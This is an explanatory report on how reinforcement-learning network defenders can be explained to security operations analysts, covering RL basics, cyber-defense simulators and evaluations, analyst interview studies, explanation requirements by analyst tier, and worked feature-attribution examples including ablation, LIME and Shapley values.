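# Explaining reinforcement-learning cyber defenders to security operators: feature attribution, interpretable rewards and language-model explanations

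## Automated defenders and the operators who supervise them

Autonomous cyber defense is the study of software agents that detect attacks on a computer network and choose the response themselves. Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. Such an agent can cut a computer off from the network, reboot it, or wipe it and restore it from a clean copy. Each of these actions interrupts somebody's work, so an organization that runs such an agent will usually want a person in charge of it. This person, the operator, approves, reverses, investigates or reports on the agent's actions. To do any of this, the operator needs some explanation of why the agent acted. That explanation is hard to produce because what the agent has learned is stored in the weights of a neural network, which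 people can't read the way they would read a firewall rule.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

The environment is everything outside the agent, which for a network defender means the machines, the legitimate users and the attacker. The state is the environment's full condition at one moment. At each time step the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores the result. The policy is the learned function, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical scoring: −2 when an attacker compromises a host (a computer on the network), −1 for restoring a host, and +0.1 for leaving things alone.

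Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected return if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards.

In an invented example that uses the rewards above, a defender suspects that an attacker holds one host. Three steps remain, γ is 0.9, and the −2 penalty applies on every step that the attacker keeps the host. Restoring the host now gives −1 and then two quiet steps, for a total value of −1 + 0.09 + 0.081, or about −0.83. Waiting through all three steps is worth +0.27 if the host is clean and −5.15 if it isn't. Restoring becomes the better choice once the chance of compromise passes about 20 percent. So a defender that has learned these rewards well will restore machines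 that are probably healthy, and an operator who doesn't know the rewards could easily take that for a mistake.

The calculation also needed a probability of compromise, because the defender couldn't see whether a compromise had occurred. The textbook model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The first assumption fails in network defense, so the usual model is the partially observable version, in which the agent receives only limited and possibly misleading evidence about the state, called an observation.

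Agents also differ in how they get from estimates to actions. Q-learning, as Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate toward the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

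The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) uses a neural network for these estimates because a table would need far too many rows. It computes one value per action and picks the highest, so it has no separate policy network.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice for cyber defenders, trains a policy network that directly outputs the probability of choosing each action, and it limits how far one round of training can shift those probabilities. Explaining a PPO agent therefore differs from explaining a DQN, which estimates the expected reward of every action, including those it did not take. The policy network's probabilities do not measure how likely an action is to succeed or how likely a machine is to be compromised.

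### What a network defender sees and does

*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes a defender for a network of eight hosts. Every five seconds, the defender receives, for each host, the number of new alerts, whether the host is up, whether a honeypot (a decoy service meant to attract intruders) is running there, whether any trap has fired, and the times of exploit attempts and contacts with decoys. This data does not include whether the attacker controls the host, which is what an operator would most like to know.

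The defender can take five kinds of action. It can isolate a host, which cuts it off from users and the rest of the network. It can reboot a host, which clears an intruder's foothold in memory but also disconnects anyone logged in. It can also raise the level of logging, deploy a decoy, or do nothing.

Ordinary work often looks like an attack to an automated defender. In the intrusion that Du and Kiekintveld trace through their network, an administrator's scripted health check produces a port scan that the defender cannot tell from an attacker's reconnaissance. A backup job also opens a login session to the same server the intruder is using.

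Some defenders receive much less information. Help Net Security's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (2026) describes an agent from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm that guards an emulated industrial network. It receives six packet counts per interval and can reset supervisory computers or the processes that run two water tanks. The best version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network, updates them at each interval and passes a compressed summary to the policy. It performed almost as well as a baseline agent that could observe the full state. But updating the guesses requires a model of the attacker's behavior, which a defender in the field may not have. An explanation of this agent would probably have to start from those guesses, since an operator can learn very little from a packet count alone.

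### The simulators

Training a defender by trial and error on a working company network would do serious damage, so researchers use simulated or emulated networks instead. Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Cyber Defence*, define a simulated network as code that keeps track of imaginary machines and an emulated network as one made of virtual machines. Each training step takes less time and computing power in simulation, but emulation behaves more like a real network.

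CybORG is among the most widely used of these environments. It sets a defending "blue" agent against an attacking "red" one on an enterprise network. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) notes that CybORG pairs its simulator with an emulator on Amazon's cloud, used to check that actions and observations match in both. The CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) are competitions built on CybORG, and the second, CAGE 2, has become a standard test. According to *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), CAGE 2 has 13 hosts in three subnets, an observation of 52 bits (four per host), and six types of action that expand to 145 once each has a target. The attacker starts among the user machines and works toward an operational server. *CybORG++* (2024) supplies a debugged version of CAGE 2 and a lighter one called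 MiniCAGE. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) describes CAGE 4, which uses teams of defenders with limited communication.

CAGE 2 describes each host in only four bits, which limits the detail of any explanation. An analyst can find that a particular bit mattered to a policy, but not that a stolen password did, because the bits don't record stolen passwords. Bates and colleagues also point out that an attacker can take a host and lose it again within a single time step, so the event appears in neither the observation nor the reward, and a log built from those two records will omit it.

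CyberBattleSim, an open-source research toolkit that Microsoft announced in *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), is deliberately abstract. According to SecurityWeek, it models a fixed network with predefined vulnerabilities, through which an attacker moves from machine to machine while a defender tries to detect and contain the intrusion. Yawning Titan, another abstract simulator, even shows the defender whether each machine is compromised. Hicks and colleagues call such observations, which no monitoring tool could provide, "magic." *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) observes that another simulator, CybORG, lacks the range of actions available to human defenders.

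### How far the agents have come

A policy usually performs worse outside its simulator, a loss researchers call the sim-to-real gap. Few studies have measured it. Du and Kiekintveld, citing the original CybORG report, give a 66 percent success rate for policies moved from the simulator to the matching emulator. Hicks and colleagues relay an account of a British government program that moved an agent from a simulator to a system of virtual machines and hardware with some success, though this took a lot of engineering.

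The most informative recent test is *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, by Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026). They trained defenders in simulation, then placed them in a network of 37 virtual machines where automated users did office work and an automated attacker operated for two hours. The defender could power off a machine or block its traffic to other subnets. It was penalized for every compromised machine and every machine it took out of service. The study compared two learned policies, one of which was exposed to false and missing alerts in training, with a hand-written rule that responds to every alert and with five people experienced in log analysis. The attacker either followed a direct route to its target or explored more widely.

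| Defender (simulated users present) | Mean cost, direct attacker | Mean cost, exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No action at all | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned policy | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned policy, trained with alert errors | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Only the policy trained with alert errors beat the rule. The plain learned policy did worse than the rule in every condition, and against the direct attacker, doing nothing cost less than any automated defense. Five people are too few for a firm estimate (three faced the direct attacker and two the exploring one), but they kept costs down by causing far less disruption than the plain learned policy, though they let the attacker do somewhat more damage. Their defensive actions cost about 800 to 1,100, compared with more than 11,000 for that policy. They were also better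 at ignoring false alarms. Nyberg and colleagues call their approach "still far from being practical to a real organization", mainly because it is sensitive to false alerts.

Du and Kiekintveld train their defender directly in the emulated network rather than in a separate simulator. After three days on one graphics processor, its losses were roughly half those of two standard algorithms. They use "operational network" to mean real software on cloud machines with scripted users and two scripted attackers, not a company's production network.

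*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) uses a PPO policy to decide which evidence to gather about a suspicious login pattern and when to reach a verdict. A language model then writes up the case, and a person approves the response. On held-out recordings from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 91 percent of the events the system flagged were real attacks, and it found 87 percent of the attacks present. Its training figures are harder to accept, because the stated reward is at most +1 per case, yet the reported average return is 8.74.

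All of these results come from testbeds or recorded data, but institutions are already interested in going further. A US Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team of AI agents, including network analysts and analytic support, as DefenseScoop reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Other kinds of AI agent could fill these roles just as well, so the plan is weak evidence of interest in reinforcement learning in particular.

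### The security operations center

The people who would work with such a defender belong to a security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for signs of attack, often around the clock. According to Vallabhaneni and colleagues, a standard center receives ten thousand to a hundred thousand alerts a day, most of them false.

Security operations centers commonly divide their analysts into three tiers, though the boundaries vary and small teams merge them. Tier 1 analysts read incoming alerts, close the false ones and pass on the rest, often with only minutes for each. Tier 2 analysts take the escalated cases, work out how far an intrusion has spread, and contain it. Tier 3 analysts, the most experienced, hunt for intruders that set off no alert, analyze malicious software, and adjust the detection rules. Any tier could have to deal with an automated defender's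 decision to isolate a machine. A tier 1 analyst might have to approve the isolation within a minute, a tier 2 analyst might have to decide whether to lift it or extend it to other machines, and a tier 3 analyst might want to know why the defender keeps isolating the same server every Friday. It takes evidence to establish what each analyst needs from an explanation, and the analysts' answers differ.

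### One decision and three ways to explain it

The running example in this report is invented. During business hours, a workstation triggers a credential-dumping alert, meaning a program appears to be copying passwords or password hashes held by the operating system. The workstation has also opened an unusual connection to a database server. The defender can monitor the workstation, isolate it or rebuild it, and its policy network assigns a probability of 0.85 to "isolate".

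This could be an intruder on the way to the customer records, or an administrator running an authorized test, in which case isolation would keep an employee from working for part of the day. The 0.85 doesn't show which, because it measures how strongly the policy favors one action over the other two. The restoring example above showed that a defender can favor a drastic action even when compromise is fairly unlikely.

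Nyberg and colleagues could count their agents' actions but could not tell what behavior the networks had encoded. The policy trained with alert errors waited on 94 percent of steps, and the plain policy waited on 85 percent. They trained a decision tree to imitate one policy, but the tree did not fully represent it. Methods intended to explain such policies better fall into three families.

Post-hoc attribution scores how much each input or time step contributed to a trained policy's action or its outcome. In the workstation example, it might divide the policy's preference for isolation among the credential alert, the database connection and the defender's other observations. This family of methods is the easiest to add to an existing defender because the policy doesn't need retraining. However, the scores don't show what reward the defender could gain by isolating the workstation.

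An interpretable reward model addresses that question. It is a reward function whose parts a person can read, whether someone designed it or an algorithm learned it. One version, reward decomposition, splits the reward and the action values into named parts that add up to the total. An operator could then see that isolation scores well on containment but badly on keeping staff at work. The parts have to be kept separate during training. Du and Kiekintveld's reward penalizes both the attacker's progress and disruption to users, but their defender receives only the combined number, so it doesn't learn a separate value for each.

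A language-model explanation layer turns the evidence record, which is structured data on the defender's state, action and attributions for one decision, into text. In SENTINEL-RL, such a layer writes the account that the analyst reads before approving a response. The language model describes the defender's decision but does not act as the defender itself. Its prose is quick to read and fits into an incident ticket, but it can sound right even when it is wrong.

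Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the policy actually responds to, and it is tested by changing inputs or actions. Plausibility, by contrast, is how reasonable the explanation seems to the reader. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn against rationalizations that are plausible but not valid, since they can raise trust without being based on how the agent decides.

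Suppose the operator reads, "Isolated because credential dumping often comes before an attacker moves to other machines." An engineer then deletes the credential alert from the defender's input, and the probability of isolation falls only from 0.85 to 0.84. When she restores the alert and deletes the database connection instead, the probability drops to 0.20. The explanation has low fidelity, though any experienced analyst would find it plausible. An operator who believed it would be surprised when the defender isolated a workstation that had made an odd database connection but had no credential alert.

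## What operators need an explanation for

When a defender proposes isolating a workstation, an analyst with a minute to approve the isolation needs a very different explanation from an auditor who reviews it a month later. It therefore helps to list the decisions that explanations must support before choosing a method.

### Five decisions

Operators make roughly five kinds of decision about a defender's actions. The times in this table are assumptions, not measurements.

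| Decision | Question to answer | Time available | Detail that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or block an action | Is isolating the workstation now better than monitoring it for longer? | Seconds to a few minutes | The main evidence, the work that isolation would interrupt, the alternatives |
| Reverse an action | Is it safe to reconnect the workstation? | Minutes to an hour, while the employee can't work | Anything learned since the isolation, and how to undo it |
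| Investigate | How did the intruder get in, and which other machines did they reach? | Hours to days | A timeline across machines, with the original logs |
| Hand over | What does the next analyst need to know? | A few minutes at the end of a shift | The current state, open questions, actions still in force |
| Report | Why did the organization interrupt this work, and was it right to? | Days to weeks | What the defender observed and did at the time, and which version of the policy was running |

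Approval is probably the hardest of these to support. Du and Kiekintveld's defender receives new observations every five seconds, so an operator who thinks for a minute is approving an action chosen twelve observations ago. The screen should show whether the defender would still choose it. The operator also has to judge whether isolating the workstation is worth the interruption, and evidence of an intrusion isn't enough by itself to show that.

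The original evidence is of little use in deciding whether to reverse an action. The credential alert stays in the log whatever happens next, so repeating it won't help an operator decide whether to reconnect the machine. A password reset or a call from the administrator who ran the test would help.

Language models can draft handovers and reports for other people to read, with some risk. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts and a model wrote together could save effort and read better. Most of the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued language models for reporting and for summarizing threat news, but a majority rejected them for detecting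 attacks and analyzing incidents.

### What analysts say they want

For *Too Much to Trust?*, Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025) spent three months asking security analysts about explanations from AI systems. They collected 248 responses to an online survey, which showed screenshots of two dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines. They also interviewed 24 analysts (nine tier 1, eleven tier 2 and four tier 3) for 30 to 70 minutes each. Everyone had at least a year of experience in a security operations center, and the median interviewee had four. Some interviewees also judged sample explanations that a GPT model had written for realistic alerts.

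The interviewees mostly wanted to know what had happened and what to do next. They asked for short summaries, recommended steps and indicators of compromise (traces of an attack, such as a known malicious domain). They rarely mentioned using detailed charts of feature contributions during live work. One said, "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations." They still valued a brief reason for the alert, so they objected mainly to length and technical detail.

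They also wanted that reason to fit their own organization. A manager said a confidence percentage would mean more with context about how the system had produced it. Another analyst complained that a popular detection platform lacked the organization's perspective, such as how important a machine is, what its user does and what normal activity looks like there. When several alerts belonged to one attack, interviewees wanted a timeline that joined them instead of a separate explanation for each.

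People with more than three years in the job had less use for basic attack descriptions and step-by-step instructions, though they thought newcomers would benefit from them. Rastogi and colleagues report that tier 1 analysts favored short summaries and direct recommendations, tier 2 analysts preferred a causal story across systems, and tier 3 analysts needed to see the model's internals, its uncertainty and its behavior over time.

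Their proposed design, CORTEX, gives every analyst a brief explanation first and lets those who need more open further layers. In their example of a phishing email, the tier 1 view shows a threat score of 91 out of 100, a note that the sender's domain is known to be malicious, and an instruction to isolate the device. The tier 2 view adds that the email arrived at 08:32, the user opened it at 08:34 and a macro ran a minute later, and that the device belongs to the head of a finance team. The tier 3 view adds feature attributions, the type of model and its training data, and codes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. CORTEX also records where each explanation came from and collects analysts' feedback.

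Even this example could confuse the tier 3 analyst it is meant for. It attributes 92 percent confidence to the sender's domain and 86 percent to the attachment. These add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't be shares of one total, and the analyst would have to ask what they mean.

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, had heard much the same from 18 practitioners recruited in 2021 and 2022. They used four kinds of explanation as prompts: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past cases and the history of the suspicious object. Practitioners found existing methods, such as highlighted features, helpful for checking whether a model worked correctly, but to deal with the security event itself they needed context and some guidance on what to do. They also worried that explanations might overload or mislead them. They did not find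 hand-written rules reliably easier to follow, especially when someone else had written them, so replacing a neural network with a long list of rules might help an operator less than expected.

### How far the findings reach

Rastogi and colleagues plot operators' trust against the complexity of an alert's explanation. Trust is low with no explanation, rises with a short and clear one, and falls when there is too much detail. To draw the curve, they coded interview statements for trust and complexity, then averaged the trust scores at each level of complexity.

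The published data don't show the fall in trust. The appendix lists 20 scored statements, two from each of ten analysts, and omits others for lack of space. Mean trust in that list is 4.75 out of 10 at low complexity, 6.5 at medium and 8.3 at high. For all ten analysts, the statement coded as more complex has the higher score. The axis of the curve runs from 1 to 5, although the scores are out of 10. The coding is also hard to accept, since "high complexity" includes a remark that only praises clear action steps. The scores may reflect how useful the analysts found the content, whatever its length. The interviews do support the weaker claim that analysts skip detail when they are in a hurry, but that doesn't necessarily mean they distrust it.

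The evidence for CORTEX itself comes from a pilot that the paper describes in a box. Analysts triaged ten alerts with either basic or CORTEX explanations. With CORTEX explanations, average time was 3.3 minutes instead of 4.1, self-reported mental workload was 18 percent lower, and analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82 percent of the time instead of 64 percent. Rastogi and colleagues don't report the number of participants, how participants were assigned to interfaces, or any statistical test. The box also appears in a passage that proposes ways to evaluate explanations, so it is best read as an illustration. Matching trust to the model's confidence is also a doubtful goal, because a model can be confident when it is wrong.

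The six findings are supported by quotes from interviews, with no survey percentages, so they are based mainly on 24 interviewees. The tier 3 requirements are based on only four. Rastogi and colleagues also describe very similar needs for each tier in their background section, citing earlier work, so the interviews may partly have filled in a scheme they already had.

A larger gap for this report is that the study was about alerts. None of the ten questions in the published interview guide is about an action that a machine has taken. An alert is a claim about the network that the analyst can confirm or dismiss. A false alert mostly wastes the analyst's time, but wrongly isolating a host stops someone else from working. To judge whether isolation was right, the operator has to compare its later consequences with those of monitoring and rebuilding.

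Operators probably want organizational context for such decisions too, and may even want it more, since the disruption from isolating a machine depends on what people use it for. Their lack of interest in how the model works may not carry over as well, because an operator deciding whether to block an isolation can use information about why the defender's policy chose it over monitoring.

The closest evidence on reinforcement-learning defenders comes from a British military research program. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) describes a dashboard that a team built for cyber analysts, with one view for following a defender step by step and another for reviewing an episode afterwards. The team concluded that the two views need different designs. It also found that explanations of the agent needed to be shown beside "Context and Remedial Actions", which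 agrees with what analysts said about alerts. But Revell does not report the number of users and describes part of the evaluation as anecdotal.

### What analysts do with explanations at work

Operators don't always use the explanations they ask for. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, by Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, records how analysts used explanation tools during a pilot deployment. The analysts made little use of the tools, and their decisions didn't become more accurate.

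Banstola and colleagues had more success after a slow start. Two of them worked for about fourteen months as tier 1 analysts in a university's security operations center and built an assistant called the Companion. It uses a language model to look up evidence about an alert and draft the report that closes the ticket. It can read the center's systems but can't change them. Between late April and the end of July 2026, six other analysts chose to use it on 108 tickets, and three of them accounted for 100 of those tickets.

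At first the Companion described its lookups in text. The text was correct, but analysts didn't want to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. In more than four weeks they ran only three tickets through it. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each source page, and analysts became much more willing to use the drafts. The median share of a draft kept in the final report rose from 50 percent on those three tickets to 96.7 percent on the next 105. Three tickets are a poor baseline, as Banstola and colleagues acknowledge, but they argue convincingly that the screenshots helped because they came straight from the service that ran the reputation check, while the language model could have invented a sentence about it.

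A screenshot can prove that the workstation connected to the database server, but not that the reinforcement-learning defender's policy chose isolation because of that connection.

Analysts accepted the Companion's evidence more readily than its judgment. They used at least part of its text on 91 percent of tickets, but agreed with its verdict on only 67 percent and kept its recommendation on 69 percent. The last figure overstates how often they accepted a recommended action, because drafts that found nothing wrong had no action to remove. Analysts removed the recommendation from 34 of the 70 tickets that the Companion classified as uncertain or malicious. This seems to conflict with the accounts of interviewees who told Rastogi and colleagues that they needed next steps most. Perhaps analysts like to see a suggested step but still want to decide for themselves.

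Local knowledge accounts for some of those removals. Analysts closed 26 of the Companion's 40 "uncertain" tickets as benign, and 15 of those 26 came from one detection rule. The rule fires when a machine appears to use a Cloudflare tunnel (a way to reach a private computer through an outside service). Students at this university often set up such tunnels. The analysts knew this, but it wasn't recorded in any system the Companion could query. This is an example of the missing organizational perspective that the interviewees complained about.

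Nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so these figures measure acceptance rather than whether the analysts were right. Center managers also restricted access to their more experienced staff.

### Does a relevant, actionable explanation earn trust?

Based on the interviews, one could argue that analysts will trust a system whose explanations are relevant to the case and help them act. This argument has several premises, some with better evidence than others.

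The interviews and the Companion study both suggest that analysts doing triage read explanations to make a decision, usually a quick one. This is less true of tier 3 analysts and engineers, who may read an explanation to find out what is wrong with the policy.

The argument then assumes that an explanation helps with a decision only if it is relevant to the case at hand and points toward something the analyst can do. Some experimental evidence supports the part about relevance. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that suggests which information to look at for each alert. With its suggestions, 13 people who weren't security analysts classified network events 21.1 percent more accurately and took 24 percent less time. The assistant gave evidence for and against each possible attack but made no recommendation, partly to avoid over-reliance, so an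 explanation can help people decide without telling them what to do.

Another claim is that analysts come to trust a system that helps them decide. The change after the screenshots fits this, but the same analysts still cut the Companion's recommendations and kept its evidence. Trusting a system's evidence doesn't seem to lead analysts to trust its recommendations.

If these premises hold, relevant and actionable explanations make people more willing to use a system. Such explanations would be evidence that the system deserves to be used only if they accompanied correct actions more often than wrong ones, and none of these studies establishes that they do. A language model can write a fluent, specific paragraph with clear next steps as easily for a mistaken isolation as for a justified one.

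According to the abstract of the study by Rastogi and colleagues, participants would accept output "even in cases of lower predictive accuracy" if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. If so, appealing explanations could lead operators to approve bad actions. Suppose a defender proposes 100 isolations, of which 40 are right, and an operator approves 70 percent of the right ones and 70 percent of the wrong ones. The operator makes 46 correct decisions: 28 approvals and 18 refusals. If appealing explanations raise both approval rates to 95 percent, the number of correct decisions drops to 41. With a defender that is right 80 times in 100, the same change would raise the number from 62 to 77. If both kinds of mistake count equally, approving more proposals indiscriminately helps only when the defender is right more than half the time, and the network tests by Nyberg and colleagues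 give little reason to assume that it will be.

The claim about accuracy has little support in the findings. The closest support is one analyst's guess that extra information that was "60%" accurate could still save time about 60 percent of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when it did. Most of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed held nearly the opposite view, that correct classification is a key factor in whether they adopt a tool.

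*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four styles of explanation with 12 analysts and 12 graduate students, who each reviewed 16 simulated alerts. Participants were right 65 percent of the time with a confidence display, 71 percent with a short written rationale, 78 percent with counterfactuals (statements of what would have changed the system's recommendation), and 82 percent with a confidence bar that opened into a rationale. The written rationale was the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Counterfactuals took the longest and demanded the most effort.

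The experiment had no condition without explanations, and each task took only about 20 seconds, so it provides little evidence about investigations. Its "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about trust, so it doesn't show whether the trust was justified. Despite these limits, Rajhans recommends written rationales as the default for junior analysts, who are the most likely to believe a bad one.

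One CORTEX example shows how easily a relevant explanation can go wrong. It describes three log lines as "brute-force access", followed by an attacker gaining administrator rights and possibly sending data out. Brute force means trying many passwords, but the log contains only one failed password, which is weak evidence. The explanation also ends with the ATT&CK code for the Windows command shell, although the log comes from a Unix-type machine. A hurried analyst could easily take that code as a sign of expertise.

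Experienced analysts catch some of these errors. The Companion once reported malware on a computer because the alert's reference notes linked to a sample of it, and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. But an organization can't count on a new recruit on the night shift to catch such an error. Operators are likely to read an explanation that is relevant and actionable, but whether they should believe it depends on its fidelity and on evidence they can check.

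### Requirements for the isolated workstation

Operators need local facts that the defender may never have received. For example, an authorized test may be in the calendar, while the defender observes only alerts and connections. If a screen mixes calendar entries with the defender's observations, the operator will think the defender considered the calendar. The requirements below keep the defender's reasons separate from everything else the organization knows. They also put the explanation in the ticket, because *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, lists weak integration with analysts' tools among the most persistent barriers.

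The tier 1 analyst has about a minute to approve or block the isolation:

An explanation should show the operator the proposed action, the workstation, its user and the work that isolation would interrupt. It should name the one or two observations that most affected the defender's choice, link each to its original log entry, and state one tested change that would have led the defender to choose differently. Under a separate heading, it should list relevant facts the defender did not have, such as an authorized test, and say "not checked" where nobody has looked. It should offer isolation, monitoring and escalation to tier 2, and state what will happen if nobody answers. It should not present the figure 0.85 as the chance that the workstation is compromised.

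The screen should show the database connection before the credential alert, since the engineer's test showed that the choice depended mainly on the connection. The analyst then knows to start by asking whether the user had a reason to open that database. Describing the tested change adds a sentence to read, but the accuracy gains from counterfactuals in Rajhans's experiment suggest that it's worth the few seconds.

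The tier 2 analyst decides whether to lift the isolation or extend it, investigates, and may hand the case to the next shift:

Operators need one timeline of alerts, logins, connections and defender actions for the workstation, the database server and any other machine that used the same account. It should mark which events the defender had observed when it acted and which were discovered later. It should also show how strongly the defender favored monitoring and rebuilding at that moment, and what it would choose now. Operators also need to see what analysts have already ruled out, what they still need to find out before reconnecting the workstation, and how to reconnect it. Analysts should be able to correct the record, and the system should keep both versions.

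The tier 3 analyst may have days, and needs to explain the decision to other people or find a fault in the policy:

An explanation tool should save the exact observation, the probability of every available action, the policy version and the reward it trained on. It should also save the attribution scores, the method that produced them and what that method compared the observation with. The tool should let the analyst change an input and rerun the decision, and it should retrieve similar past decisions with their outcomes. It should record whether the action was right separately from whether the explanation was accurate.

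Revell recommends that last separation for evaluations. It's also useful in daily work, because a faithful explanation of a bad decision helps a tier 3 analyst find out what to fix. If the defender isolates the same server every Friday, comparing the records from those Fridays might lead her to a weekly backup job whose login the policy treats as an intruder's.

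## Attributing one action to the policy's inputs

An analyst who wants to know why the defender isolated the workstation can score each of the policy's inputs by how much it contributed to that action. Most methods need only a copy of the policy that she can run on altered inputs. But the scores depend on decisions she makes beforehand, so two careful analysts can get different scores for the same action.

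### Setting up the calculation

The analyst has to choose which of the policy's outputs to explain. A PPO policy network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each action. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Operators will find probabilities easier to read, but they flatten out near 0 and 1, so an input that further strengthens a strong preference gets almost no credit. Logits don't flatten, but only the differences between them affect the probabilities. An alert that adds 2 to the logits for both isolating and monitoring doesn't affect the choice between them. For an operator choosing between those two actions, the difference between their logits is probably the most useful number to explain. For a DQN, the analyst would explain an action value instead, and the attribution scores would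 be in units of reward.

She also needs a baseline, which is what the policy receives in place of an input she hides. A neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so she can't leave one out. She can substitute zero or a typical value, or use values from many recorded observations and average the policy's outputs.

The person computing the attribution then decides what counts as one input. In CAGE 2, they could score each of the 52 bits separately, or treat the four bits for each host as one input and get 13 scores, which are easier for an operator to read.

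Suppose the organization has retrained its defender since the engineer's test, in which the policy hardly responded to the credential alert. The new policy also gives isolation a probability of 0.85, but it responds to the evidence differently. The analyst labels the credential alert C, the database connection D and business hours H. She leaves all other observations unchanged. To hide any of the three inputs, she replaces it with values from a month of ordinary recordings and averages the results.

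| Inputs revealed | Probability of "isolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| C | 0.40 |
| D | 0.20 |
| H | 0.10 |
| C and D | 0.90 |
| C and H | 0.35 |
| D and H | 0.20 |
| C, D and H | 0.85 |

The alert alone raises the probability by 0.30 and the connection alone raises it by 0.10, but together they raise it by 0.80, so half of that rise appears only when both are present. Attribution methods differ a good deal in how they handle such a joint effect.

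### Gradients, ablation and LIME

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. This method takes the least computation, because one forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for all inputs. It needs access to the network's weights, and it suits security data poorly, because an alert has either fired or not, so a tiny change in that input has no practical meaning. Gradients of the probability also shrink as the policy becomes more certain. The slope of a softmax probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is about 0.13 at a probability of 0.85 and about 0.01 at 0.99. An input could therefore be decisive and still get a gradient close to zero. Explaining the logit instead avoids this problem, although the network itself can also have flat regions where gradients are close to zero.

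Ablation hides one input at a time and reruns the policy, so n inputs take n + 1 runs. Hiding the credential alert lowers the probability of isolation by 0.65, from 0.85 to 0.20. Hiding the database connection lowers it by 0.50, and hiding business hours raises it by 0.05. The three effects add up to 1.10, although the probability rose by only 0.75 from the baseline, because hiding either the alert or the connection removes their joint effect, so ablation counts it twice. Ablation can also undercount. If two products report the same event and the policy needs only one report, hiding either one changes nothing and both score zero.

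A major advantage of ablation is that each score comes from a test an operator can understand. The statement "Without the credential alert, the probability of isolation would have been 0.20" is close to a counterfactual explanation, a type that Saulières found under-represented in reinforcement-learning research.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many altered copies of the observation, runs the policy once on each and fits a simple equation to the results, usually a weighted sum of the inputs. The analyst chooses the number of copies, and copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. In the workstation example, the eight combinations in the table can serve as the copies. If each hidden input halves a copy's weight, the fitted coefficients are 0.53 for C, 0.37 for D and −0.03 for H. If all copies weigh the same, they are 0.475, 0.300 and −0.025. The coefficients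 differ only because the analyst weighted the copies differently. The equation is also an approximation. With equal weights, it predicts a probability of 0.76 for the real observation, where the policy gives 0.85, and an analyst who reports LIME coefficients should report that gap too.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an attribution, the inputs are the players, and v(S) is the policy's output when the analyst reveals only the inputs in the set S. The Shapley value of input i, out of n inputs, is

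φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The right-hand bracket is the amount that i adds when it joins S. The left-hand bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In other words, the analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. Three inputs have six orders:

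| Order of revealing | C adds | D adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, D, H | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| C, H, D | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| D, C, H | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| D, H, C | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| H, C, D | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| H, D, C | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.475 | 0.300 | −0.025 |

The formula gives the same result for the credential alert: 0.30/3 + 0.70/6 + 0.25/6 + 0.65/3 = 0.475. The three values sum to 0.75, the rise from 0.10 to 0.85. They match LIME's equal-weight coefficients only because no effect in this example requires all three inputs at once.

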